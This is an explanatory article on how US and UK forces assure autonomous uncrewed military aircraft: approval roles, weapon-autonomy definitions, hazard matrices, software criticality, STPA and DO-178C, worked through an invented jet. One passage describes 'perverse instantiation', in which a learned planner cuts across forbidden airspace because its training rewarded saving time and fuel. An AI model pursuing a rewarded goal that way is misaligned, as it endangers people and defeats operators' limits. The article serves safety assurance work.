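# How armed forces assure autonomous uncrewed aircraft under human supervision

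## Who approves a military uncrewed aircraft, and what human supervision means

An autonomous uncrewed aircraft carries no crew and is flown by its own software. Under human supervision, a person on the ground or in another aircraft sets its tasks, watches it and can intervene, but does not steer it continuously. Before it flies, an armed force needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave as required. Engineers supply some of that evidence by analysing designs and proving properties of the software, and testers supply more by flying the aircraft. Other officials then decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

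In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). The defence company Anduril builds the YFQ-44A for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, through which the US Air Force is buying "drone wingmen" to fly with its fighters. The pilot sent high-level directives, and software on the YFQ-44A turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Two test units took part, along with a software engineering group, an experimental unit and the offices responsible for the F-22 and the drones' autonomy software. Neither that article nor ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* names the official who cleared the drone to fly, a decision that the Air Force's standing rules divide among several people.

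### Buyer, airworthiness authority, tester and risk owner

The buyer writes the requirements, signs the contract and answers for cost and schedule. For US Air Force aircraft, the buyer is a programme office, usually within the Life Cycle Management Center, which acquires and supports the service's aircraft. In the United Kingdom, it is a team in Defence Equipment and Support, the procurement arm of the Ministry of Defence. A newer Pentagon office for uncrewed systems now coordinates strategy and spending on autonomy across the US services. However, most of the money and the buying appear to stay with the military departments, according to *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

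Buyers work under pressure to deliver. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, praised the October flight as a step towards "delivering capability to the warfighter at unprecedented speed". Speed is a reasonable aim for a buyer, but it is also why someone else judges airworthiness, which is the fitness of an aircraft in a given configuration to fly safely within stated limits. In the US Air Force, a senior engineer called the Technical Airworthiness Authority makes that judgement. The engineer and the buyer both belong to the Life Cycle Management Center, so the separation between them lies in who may sign off on airworthiness.

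The authority can certify a finished design or issue a narrower flight release for an aircraft still in test, limited to one configuration and to set speeds, heights and airspace. New designs need the narrower release because much of the evidence for certification does not exist until they fly. The US Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* presents the programme's prototypes as a way to evaluate airworthiness, flight autonomy and the integration of mission systems, so someone had to approve their flights before that evaluation was complete. The configuration includes software, so a new version of a route planner can require the authority to review its approval even if the airframe is unchanged.

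Britain separates the regulator more fully from the buyer. The government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people aboard. The authority is separate from the organisations that buy and fly the aircraft. It writes the rules, certifies new types and audits compliance. An engineer in the buying team is still responsible for the airworthiness of the design, and a separate office in the operating service issues the document that releases the type to service.

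Aircraft are tested in stages to find out what they do, with more independent testers in the later stages. For both drone wingmen, the YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, Breaking Defense (2025) described development work led by the vendors, followed by further trials at Edwards Air Force Base and then operational assessments by the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis. The earliest evidence therefore comes from the companies selling the aircraft. The Air Force also has an operational test centre that does not report to the buyer. Above it, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of the largest weapons programmes. British test crews work at Boscombe Down with QinetiQ, a private company, under a long-term contract.

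Testing cannot remove all risk, so a named official has to accept what remains. In the United States, acquisition officials make this decision. The programme manager can accept lower risks, more senior officials must accept the serious ones, and a representative of the units that will fly the aircraft must agree to the most dangerous. In Britain, the decision falls to "duty holders", commanders in the chain of command that operates the aircraft, who answer personally for risk to life among their own people and the public. They can refuse to fly an aircraft that the procurement team considers finished.

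Civil regulators have no formal role in approving military aircraft. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on which international civil aviation rests, excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service. US and UK law make the same distinction, so the US Federal Aviation Administration and the UK Civil Aviation Authority do not certify combat drones. Military authorities often use civil standards, but by choice. The treaty does require governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own military, customs and police aircraft, and a military jet that crosses civil airspace still has to fit in with the traffic there.

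### Flying safely and choosing targets

Everything above concerns whether an aircraft can fly without hurting people or exceeding its limits. Different rules and officials govern whether it may select and engage targets. Public debate about "autonomous drones" tends to treat these two questions as one.

In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules on targets. It excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. The directive would not apply to an unarmed drone wingman that could take off, plan its own route and land without anyone touching the controls, but the aircraft would still need just as much evidence of airworthiness. The directive requires senior reviews of most autonomous weapons, in addition to whatever the airworthiness engineers require.

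The approvals differ in the standard applied as well as in who signs. In the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department explicitly says it does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. An airworthiness engineer, by contrast, can ground an aircraft until doubts about it are resolved.

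One test programme can help answer both questions. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, November 2026) reports the aircraft's first missile firing. The Air Force explained that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon, and whether it carried out operator commands precisely. Handling with a missile in the bay is a matter of airworthiness. Carrying out commands precisely matters for both questions, because an aircraft that carries out a command to turn incorrectly may do the same with a command to fire.

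### Degrees of supervision

Under remote control, a person steers the aircraft continuously over a data link. Under supervised autonomy, the aircraft steers itself while a person sets tasks, watches and can step in. Under unsupervised autonomy, the aircraft operates with nobody able to step in, either because its operators planned it that way or because the link has failed. These terms describe how an aircraft is operating at a given moment more than what type of aircraft it is. Any supervised aircraft becomes unsupervised when it loses its data connection with the supervisor, which is called lost link, and stays so until the connection returns. Even a remotely controlled aircraft needs some autonomy in case the link is lost.

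The supervisor must also be able to intervene in time. In a hypothetical case, one person oversees a jet whose learned route planner must keep it inside its assigned airspace. A learned planner's behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, not from hand-written rules. If the jet turns towards a boundary 5 kilometres away at 250 metres per second, it will reach the boundary in 20 seconds. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and send a command, and the jet has to turn away. A supervisor who is looking at another screen will probably not react soon enough.

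For weapons, the directive draws its lines around the choice of target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank candidates and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps the choice. Homing missiles of the "fire and forget" kind fall here if the operators' procedures make it likely that the missile will see only the chosen targets.
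- An autonomous weapon system can, after activation, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets an operator intervene and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The last definition requires intervention in time, so the 20-second problem applies to it. The first is imprecise about what counts as a specific target group. It might be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks.

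"Semi-autonomous" causes particular trouble because people also use it of flying. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, wrote of the YFQ-44A's "semiautonomous piloting", which has nothing to do with who picks targets. The labels for flying and firing can vary independently:

| Situation | Flying | Firing, in US terms |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot on the ground steers the jet and picks the target for a homing missile | Remote control | Semi-autonomous |
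| The jet flies itself, unarmed, while a person watches | Supervised autonomy | No label: the directive does not apply |
| The jet flies itself and the supervisor picks each target | Supervised autonomy | Semi-autonomous |
| The jet flies itself and picks targets, and the supervisor can stop it in time | Supervised autonomy | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The jet loses its link and flies home, still unable to fire at anything a person has not picked | Unsupervised autonomy | Semi-autonomous |

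A system's label may also rest on policy rather than engineering. Just Security points to Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target, so forces reportedly run the drones as semi-autonomous, although they could plausibly operate autonomously. Anyone assuring such a system needs evidence about the operators' procedures and about whatever in the software stops the drone from attacking without approval, because tests of the drone's abilities would not show that it waits for the operator's decision.

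These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The revision was still under way after September's United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on the Washington Post.

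### Autonomy, AI and machine learning

Autonomy concerns what a system does without a person. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of techniques for getting machines to do things that seem to need intelligence, and machine learning is the branch of AI in which behaviour comes from training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from AI, and counts both machine learning and complex hand-written rules as AI. A drone can therefore be autonomous without any learned component. Software that labels photographs for an analyst may be AI that is entirely learned, but it isn't autonomous in the guidebook's sense because it takes no physical action.

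Autonomy and learning raise different problems for testers. Autonomy removes the pilot, who on a crewed aircraft catches many faults that nobody foresaw. The guidebook says this shifts safety responsibilities and risks from the user to the designer, developer and tester. With learning, engineers often cannot tell from a component's code how it will behave, and the department warns that "black box" components perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. The invented jet's route planner poses both problems, whereas a hand-written autopilot poses mainly the first.

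It also helps to distinguish flight autonomy from mission autonomy. Flight autonomy is the software that keeps the aircraft flying, including take-off, navigation and landing. Mission autonomy chooses how to carry out a task and sends commands to the flight controls. On the October flight, mission autonomy worked out how to fulfil the F-22 pilot's directives, and flight autonomy held the jet steady through the resulting manoeuvres. This division lets developers keep the flight software small and stable while changing the mission software often. But it protects the aircraft only if the flight software can reject a bad command. Otherwise, if the invented jet's planner (mission autonomy) orders a route across the boundary, flight software that is working correctly will follow it.

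### Two kinds of confidence

Officials often ask for confidence without specifying what kind. The 2023 directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will function as anticipated but doesn't quantify it. According to Adevărul, the draft text at the September talks required autonomous weapons to work predictably and safely until negotiators removed that requirement. Two quite different kinds of evidence could support a claim that software is predictable.

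Software is *probabilistically predictable* when people have observed it long enough, in varied enough conditions, to show with stated confidence that it behaves acceptably at a measured rate. If the limit for the invented jet is one airspace breach per 100,000 flight hours, testers might claim to be 95 per cent confident that the planner breaches less often than that in the weather, traffic and shapes of airspace they sampled. This claim allows for an occasional breach. It also covers only the conditions sampled, so it may no longer hold if the jet moves to a region with stronger winds.

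Software is *formally verified* when someone has proved mathematically that it satisfies a stated property in every case covered by stated assumptions. Here, the proof might show that no route the planner produces crosses the boundary, provided that the jet knows its position to within 50 metres and the wind stays below 40 metres per second. The proof doesn't rely on a sample of cases, so it rules out even rare exceptions within those assumptions. It covers only the stated property, though, so the planner could still steer the jet into another aircraft inside the boundary.

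Neither claim implies the other. A planner might fly for years without a breach and have no proof. Even with a valid proof, it might breach every week if an enemy jams its satellite navigation that often and its position error passes 50 metres. How often the assumptions fail has to be measured, so even a fully proved planner needs some statistical evidence before anyone can compare it with a limit in breaches per flight hour.

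## Hazard analysis and the requirements it produces

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out limits, such as one airspace breach per 100,000 flight hours, and to decide which properties to prove. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their causes and the safeguards against them. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. For the invented jet, one hazard is flying at the boundary with too little room left to turn. The accident would be a collision with an airliner on the other side.

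US programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). It applies to all of the department's equipment, but binds a company only when a contract cites it. Unless the contract also names specific tasks, only the definitions and the general process are mandatory. Functional hazard analysis, in which analysts work out what would happen if each function of a system failed, is one of the optional tasks, so a buyer who wants it must specify it in the contract.

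### From hazard to accepted risk

Analysts begin by searching the hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people) and conditions of use for anything that could cause harm. They also draw on accident records and experience with similar systems. A tracking system, open to both the contractor and the government, records each hazard with its risk ratings, its safeguards and the evidence that they work.

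The analysts then rate how bad the resulting accident could be:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
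- Negligible: anything less.

Under these definitions, losses can be financial as well as human, so the crash of a $20 million jet in an empty desert is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt.

They also rate how probable the accident is, and a matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. The numerical bands below are an example from an appendix. Programmes can set their own but have to document them.

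| Probability of the accident | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

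A further level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to this level. A catastrophic hazard never rates Low, however improbable it is.

Engineers then choose safeguards, in a fixed order of preference. For the invented jet, the order might work out as follows:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. The planner could pick only from routes that engineers had checked in advance, so it could not order a route across the boundary.
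2. Change the design to reduce the risk. The planner's map could show a boundary several kilometres inside the real one.
3. Add a device that interrupts the sequence of events. This could be a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately assured component that watches the planner and overrides it before the jet crosses the boundary.
4. Add a warning, such as an alarm on the supervisor's console.
5. Rely on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment. The supervisor could learn to check every route by eye.

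Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone to control catastrophic and critical hazards. Telling the supervisor to pay attention is therefore a poor safeguard against a hazard that could kill people.

Engineers verify each safeguard by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection, and a named official accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. If accident reports later reveal a new hazard or show that a known one is worse than expected, an official has to accept the revised risk too.

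*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper about borrowing from a car-safety standard, criticizes the military standard for doing little to define which safeguards suit which level of risk. That seems fair for the matrix above, where a rating of Serious doesn't require any particular safeguard, but the rules for software are more specific.

### The airspace hazard in the matrix

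Three assumptions are enough to place the invented jet in the matrix. It breaches its airspace once per 100,000 flight hours, its airframe lasts 5,000 hours, and one breach in 1,000 has a fatal outcome. Over the life of one aircraft:

(1 ÷ 100,000) breaches per hour × 5,000 hours × (1 ÷ 1,000) fatal outcomes per breach = 5 in 100,000

That is in the Remote band. Since the accident would be catastrophic, the risk is Serious.

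The top of the Remote band is a thousand times the bottom, so with the other assumptions unchanged, the risk would still be Serious if the jet breached its airspace at any rate between once every 5,000 hours and once every 5 million hours. The matrix is therefore no basis for choosing a limit of one breach per 100,000 hours over any other in that range. Someone has to choose the limit on other grounds, such as how many breaches would be tolerable for neighbouring air traffic.

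The rating is much more sensitive to the unit of exposure. Per flight hour, the probability of a fatal outcome is 1 in 100 million, which is Improbable, and the risk drops to Medium. Over the lives of a fleet of 400 jets, the expected number of fatal outcomes is 0.02. Applying the bands to the whole fleet would make that Probable and the risk High. The band descriptions refer to the life of an item, which favours calculating the probability per aircraft, but the appendix also allows flight hours. Readers therefore need to know which unit a programme used to interpret a "Serious" rating.

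### Why software gets a level of rigour instead

The calculation assumed a known breach rate. For a fuel pump, an engineer can estimate such a rate from the records of similar pumps. The Department of Defense rules this out for software, on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Most software is specific to one application. It also doesn't wear out, so a fault is present from the first day and causes trouble whenever certain inputs trigger it. Ten thousand hours over the sea without incident are therefore little evidence of how a planner will perform near a crowded coast.

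The department instead rates software by the severity of the accident and by how much control the software has. These two ratings give a criticality index, which sets the level of rigour, or how much design, checking and testing the software needs.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
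| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
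| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further work.

These numbers measure how much work the software requires, not how risky it is. If the programme does not do the work, it has to record the risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk.

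### When a supervisor or a safeguard lowers the demand

Putting a person in charge often doesn't reduce the work required on software when the worst possible accident is catastrophic. Software in category 2, where a supervisor has time to step in, has the same index as software in category 1, so the invented jet's developers have just as much work to do. The index changes from 1 to 2 only in category 3. If the worst accident were critical rather than catastrophic, the same supervisor would reduce the work, because the index would go from 1 to 2. For negligible accidents, the index is 4 in every category that has any effect on safety.

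A supervisor must also be quick enough to count as a safeguard. That is unlikely when the jet is 20 seconds from the boundary, so the planner probably belongs in category 1.

Relying on a supervisor can also make more software critical. The program that raises the alarm on the console is in category 2 because it displays information on which an operator must act immediately. If a missed alarm could lead to deaths, that program also has an index of 1 and needs as much work as the planner it was meant to guard against.

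A runtime monitor doesn't automatically put the planner in category 3 either. The definition requires redundant, independent mechanisms, so a single monitor may not be enough. It also requires a "control entity" to complete the planner's command, but the standard doesn't define that term. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines it as a human or software with authority to command the vehicle. Under that definition, software could hold each of the planner's routes until it had checked the route, without needing a person.

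Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, conclude that a learned function that could cause a catastrophe would probably be unable to meet index 1. That index calls for analysis of the code, including checks of whether the tests have exercised every condition that can change a decision. Such analysis reveals a lot about how conventional software will behave, but a neural network's behaviour lies in numbers set by training, and the code that multiplies them is much the same whatever the network does. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing the function's autonomy until it reaches category 3, the lowest they consider possible for software that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information.

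That still leaves index 2, which requires analysis of the design. The Navy researchers list as an open question what this analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

The learned planner can therefore have two different risk ratings. The calculation from the breach rate gave a Serious risk. But if the planner is in category 1 and the programme can't complete the code analysis, the software rules make its contribution to risk High, even if the measured breach rate is very low. The department doesn't accept a good record as a substitute for understanding the software. A record covers only the conditions in which it was collected, even if it includes millions of simulated hours.

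### Requirements for the invented jet

A hazard analysis is useful to designers when it produces requirements that someone can test. For the jet, engineers could start by dividing the permitted breach rate among its possible causes. Suppose they allot half of it, or one breach per 200,000 hours, to bad routes from the planner, and the other half to everything else, including lost link, navigation errors and out-of-date maps. If the planner produces a route across the boundary once per 1,000 hours, the monitor has to stop at least 995 in every 1,000 of those routes.

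The monitor also needs a set distance from the boundary at which to act. The worst case is a jet flying straight at the boundary at 250 metres per second with a 40 metre-per-second tailwind. A turn in a 60-degree bank lasts about 25 seconds and takes the jet about 3.6 kilometres towards the boundary, and the wind carries it another kilometre in that time. Allowing for a 50-metre position error and one second for the monitor to react and the jet to bank brings the total to about 5 kilometres.

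If a supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice and respond, the jet covers another 4.35 kilometres in that time, so the alarm has to sound at least 9.3 kilometres from the boundary. At 5 kilometres, the supervisor can no longer respond in time, and only the monitor can prevent a crossing.

| Part | Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Orders a route across the boundary no more than once per 1,000 flight hours, in the conditions for which it is approved | Simulation, then flight trials |
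| Monitor | Starts a turn at least 5 km before the boundary, and stops at least 995 in 1,000 crossing routes | Feed it bad routes, strong winds and false positions |
| Lost link | After 10 seconds without contact, the jet takes no new routes from the planner and flies a checked route to a holding area inside the boundary, with the monitor still running | Cut the link in every phase of flight |
| Supervisor | Orders a turn within 15 seconds of the alarm in at least 95 per cent of trials, with a normal workload | Simulator trials with operational crews |

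This scheme assigns the supervisor no share of the breach rate, so if the monitor and planner meet their targets, the jet stays within its limit even if the supervisor never responds. A programme that wanted to count on the supervisor would need evidence of how people perform late in a long shift.

The requirements also need different kinds of evidence. The planner's requirement is a rate, so testers have to measure it. The turning distance follows from geometry, so engineers might be able to prove that the monitor always leaves enough room if the wind and position error stay within the stated limits. The target of 995 in 1,000 then has to cover cases where either exceeds its limit.

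Multiplying the planner's failure rate by the monitor's is valid only if the two fail independently. If both take their position from the same satellite receiver and an enemy jams it, the planner may produce a bad route just when the monitor can't detect one. The monitor could then miss nearly every bad route that matters and still pass a test with random faults.

### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

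Most of these requirements deal with parts that fail or perform badly, but accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such cases. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem and look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, whether or not anything has broken.

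Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command uses the method. Analysts first identify the losses that the people involved want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could lead to each unsafe command or cause the system to carry out a safe command badly.

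On the invented jet, the four ways produce cases like these:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | Air traffic controllers shrink the airspace during the flight, the planner sends no new route, and the old route crosses the new boundary |
| It is given when it would cause a hazard | The monitor orders a turn away from the boundary and into the path of another aircraft |
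| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The planner sends a good route home when the jet is 3 km from the boundary and no longer has room to turn |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The monitor turns the jet away but hands back control after a few seconds, and the planner heads for the boundary again |

The shrinking airspace illustrates the last step. Suppose the controllers move the boundary inwards during the flight. The supervisor's console receives the new boundary, but the planner and the monitor still use the one that the ground crew loaded before take-off. The planner routes the jet within the old boundary, the monitor checks its position against the same boundary, and the supervisor assumes that the jet has the new one. The jet then leaves its airspace even though no component has failed. This suggests a requirement missing from the earlier list: the planner, monitor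 and console must confirm that they hold the same version of the boundary, and the jet must go to its holding area if they don't.

Functional hazard analysis would find some of these cases too. Under the Pentagon's standard, analysts consider functions that are lost, degraded, faulty, late or out of sequence, and they examine the interfaces between components. That covers a planner that sends no route, a bad route or a late one. A careful analyst might also find the stale boundary by examining the interface between the console and the jet. But functional hazard analysis starts from a function that has gone wrong, while STPA starts from a command and its circumstances. This makes STPA better suited to finding the monitor that turns the jet into the path of other traffic, because that monitor is working as designed.

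Functional hazard analysis rates functions by severity, control category and criticality index, so the programme knows how much work each piece of software needs. STPA identifies unsafe commands and scenarios and produces test cases, but it doesn't provide these ratings. This is probably why the Army office uses STPA to supplement the standard process, with its steps feeding into the usual ones for finding hazards and safeguards.

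The evidence that STPA finds more hazards is encouraging but limited. Mutuel reports that when the Army office applied it to a planned family of aircraft and drones, the analysts discovered missing interfaces and generated test cases that spanned engineering disciplines. However, the briefing contains no count of the hazards each method found. A more convincing comparison would have separate teams analyse the same aircraft and would record the hazards each team found and missed, and the hours it spent.

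### How the services have extended the method

The 2012 standard predates the current generation of learned components, and the Pentagon and the services have added to it in different ways.

The precepts guide, which updates one from 2007, contains nine precepts for programme managers, twelve for operators and fifteen for designers of uncrewed systems. They are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should document its engineering reasons, and the official who accepts risk should review and approve any added risk. The Department of Defense also expects each programme to write new precepts as it discovers hazards of its own.

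One concern in the guide is "perverse instantiation", in which an AI system causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. A planner trained to save time and fuel might cut across a corner of forbidden airspace if its training did not penalise that enough. Engineers looking for broken parts could easily miss this, because the planner would be doing what its training rewarded.

The Navy contributed a trial of hazard analysis on learned functions. Nagy, Sivapragasam and a colleague devised a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person, riding part of the way on pickup trucks and then walking. A trained mission planner supplies the waypoints. Near the recipient, a separate function switches navigation to a neural network that recognises images. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident. The researchers based the system's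 architecture, code and tests on real naval research.

They used the trial to develop templates for the analysis and ways to reduce the autonomy of learned functions. With the switching function, the invented jet's designers could let the learned planner choose routes only while the jet is well inside the boundary, and have a simple hand-written planner take over near the edge. The learned planner would then control the jet in fewer situations where it could do harm, but engineers would also have to assure the switch.

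Related Navy work has produced a list of fourteen tasks for developing AI functions, according to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023). The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and which ones a programme does depends on how much confidence it needs. They replace some of the code analysis that doesn't work on neural networks with questions developers can answer. Good answers to all the questions would give reviewers something to examine, but would not show that a network is safe.

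The Army's adapted assessment covers more of a learned component's life cycle. Mutuel identifies concerns that begin with the training data and continue into service, including whether the data cover the hazards, whether the training and test models are independent, and how developers prune a trained network to make it smaller. A pruned planner might still perform well on average but no longer handle a rare airspace shape.

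The Army office also wants to combine its assessments of the risk from the equipment and the risk from how commanders use it, which it has usually kept separate. This makes sense for an aircraft that chooses its own route. The invented jet's risk depends heavily on whether its commander sends it over an empty sea or next to a busy air corridor, and its designers can't control that decision.

### Whether a new standard has arrived

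The Pentagon has been working on a successor, MIL-STD-882F, for more than five years. Air Force Materiel Command drafted one in January 2021. Its cover letter, which Green quotes, called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI, because analysts had long assumed that software was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. The draft included AI in the process for assuring software and defined some safety tasks for contractors. However, its equivalent of the software matrix, an AI criticality matrix with its own index, was unfinished.

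The Pentagon then set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, replace it with a civilian standard or combine the two. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The new version still needed a recommendation from the group and approval from a standards council. The only change the Pentagon had issued, in September 2023, concerned harm to civilians.

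The Department of Defense does not appear to have issued the new version since. In June 2026, a commercial catalogue still listed the department's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the 2012 standard with that one change, as the current edition. A supplement from the Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, AEDC (2026), is also based on that edition but is stricter, treating Serious software risks as High. For now, a learned planner is still assessed with the 2012 software matrix, plus any additions made by a service or test centre.

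### Hazards that nobody has imagined

Critics of hazard analysis object that analysts can't list hazards they haven't imagined. The objection is particularly strong for learned components, which can fail in ways no engineer would have thought of. Nagy and Sivapragasam accept much of this objection and refer to "unknown, unanalyzable, and untestable factors" in learned functions.

One reply is that analysts who consider all four kinds of unsafe command for every command in the diagram will find cases that a free discussion would miss. This works only for what is in the diagram. If the team leaves out the office that publishes airspace changes, nobody will consider what happens when a change fails to reach the jet. Even with a complete diagram, someone still has to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous.

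Analysts can also reuse what others have learned. The standard requires them to consider accident data and experience with similar systems, and some researchers have compiled lists of hazards for AI. Charnetzki's (2025) case study of a text-generating system offers six critical scenarios as a starting point for other analyses. One is a user who relies on the system too much or too little, which applies just as well to the supervisor of a jet. Such lists keep people from forgetting known hazards, but they can't include hazards nobody has encountered, and few forces have much experience with learned route planners.

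A more varied team can help with that. Mutuel attributes success with STPA largely to choosing the right team, which should include operators, maintainers, engineers and trainers. A maintainer, for example, may well know that crews sometimes load yesterday's map. But if the result depends so heavily on the team, a different team would probably have produced a different list, and nobody can tell from one list how much is missing.

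The best reply, in my view of the balance of these arguments, is to choose safeguards that work without a complete list of causes.

The monitor on the invented jet turns it away from the boundary whether it is heading there because of a gap in the training data, a software fault or something no engineer has seen before. The analysts had to foresee only that the jet might cross the boundary, and there are far fewer bad outcomes than causes. The monitor does not prevent outcomes that nobody listed, such as the jet circling inside its airspace until it runs out of fuel. The monitor itself can also fail for unforeseen reasons.

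Programmes can also keep looking for hazards after the aircraft enters service, as the standard requires. This finds hazards that nobody imagined, but sometimes through an accident. It works best when crews report minor events, such as a monitor intervening more often than expected, and when someone has the authority to restrict flying while engineers investigate.

Even with these replies, a programme cannot claim that its list of hazards is complete. The figure of 5 in 100,000 for the invented jet covers only fatal outcomes from airspace breaches. The total for every hazard in the tracking system would be larger but would still leave out the hazards that nobody had entered.

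## Certification rules and development records

Once hazard analysis has set the level of rigour for a piece of software, its developers have to show that they met it. Their evidence is mostly records: requirements, designs, code, reviews and test results, linked so that an outsider can check them. Engineers call this development assurance. It is based on the idea that careful, checked work leaves fewer mistakes, even if nobody can count the ones that remain.

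### What DO-178C requires

Most developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a civil standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Military authorities often accept the standard too. It is not compulsory, even for airliners. EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, treats it as one acceptable method, according to its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and can approve another that makes the software equally safe.

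Developers first establish the worst effect a software failure could have. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, each of five failure categories corresponds to an assurance level, from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
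|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No coverage target |

A typical objective is that the detailed requirements agree with the broader ones above them. At level A, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with only five at level C.

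Traceability holds the records together. For the runtime monitor on the invented jet, the chain might run like this:

1. System requirement: the jet starts a turn at least 5 kilometres before the boundary.
2. High-level software requirement: ten times a second, the monitor calculates the distance to the boundary and decides whether to order a turn.
3. Low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it: order a turn if the jet is near the boundary and is either closing on it or relying on an out-of-date position.
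4. The lines of code that do this.
5. Tests written from the requirements, with their results.

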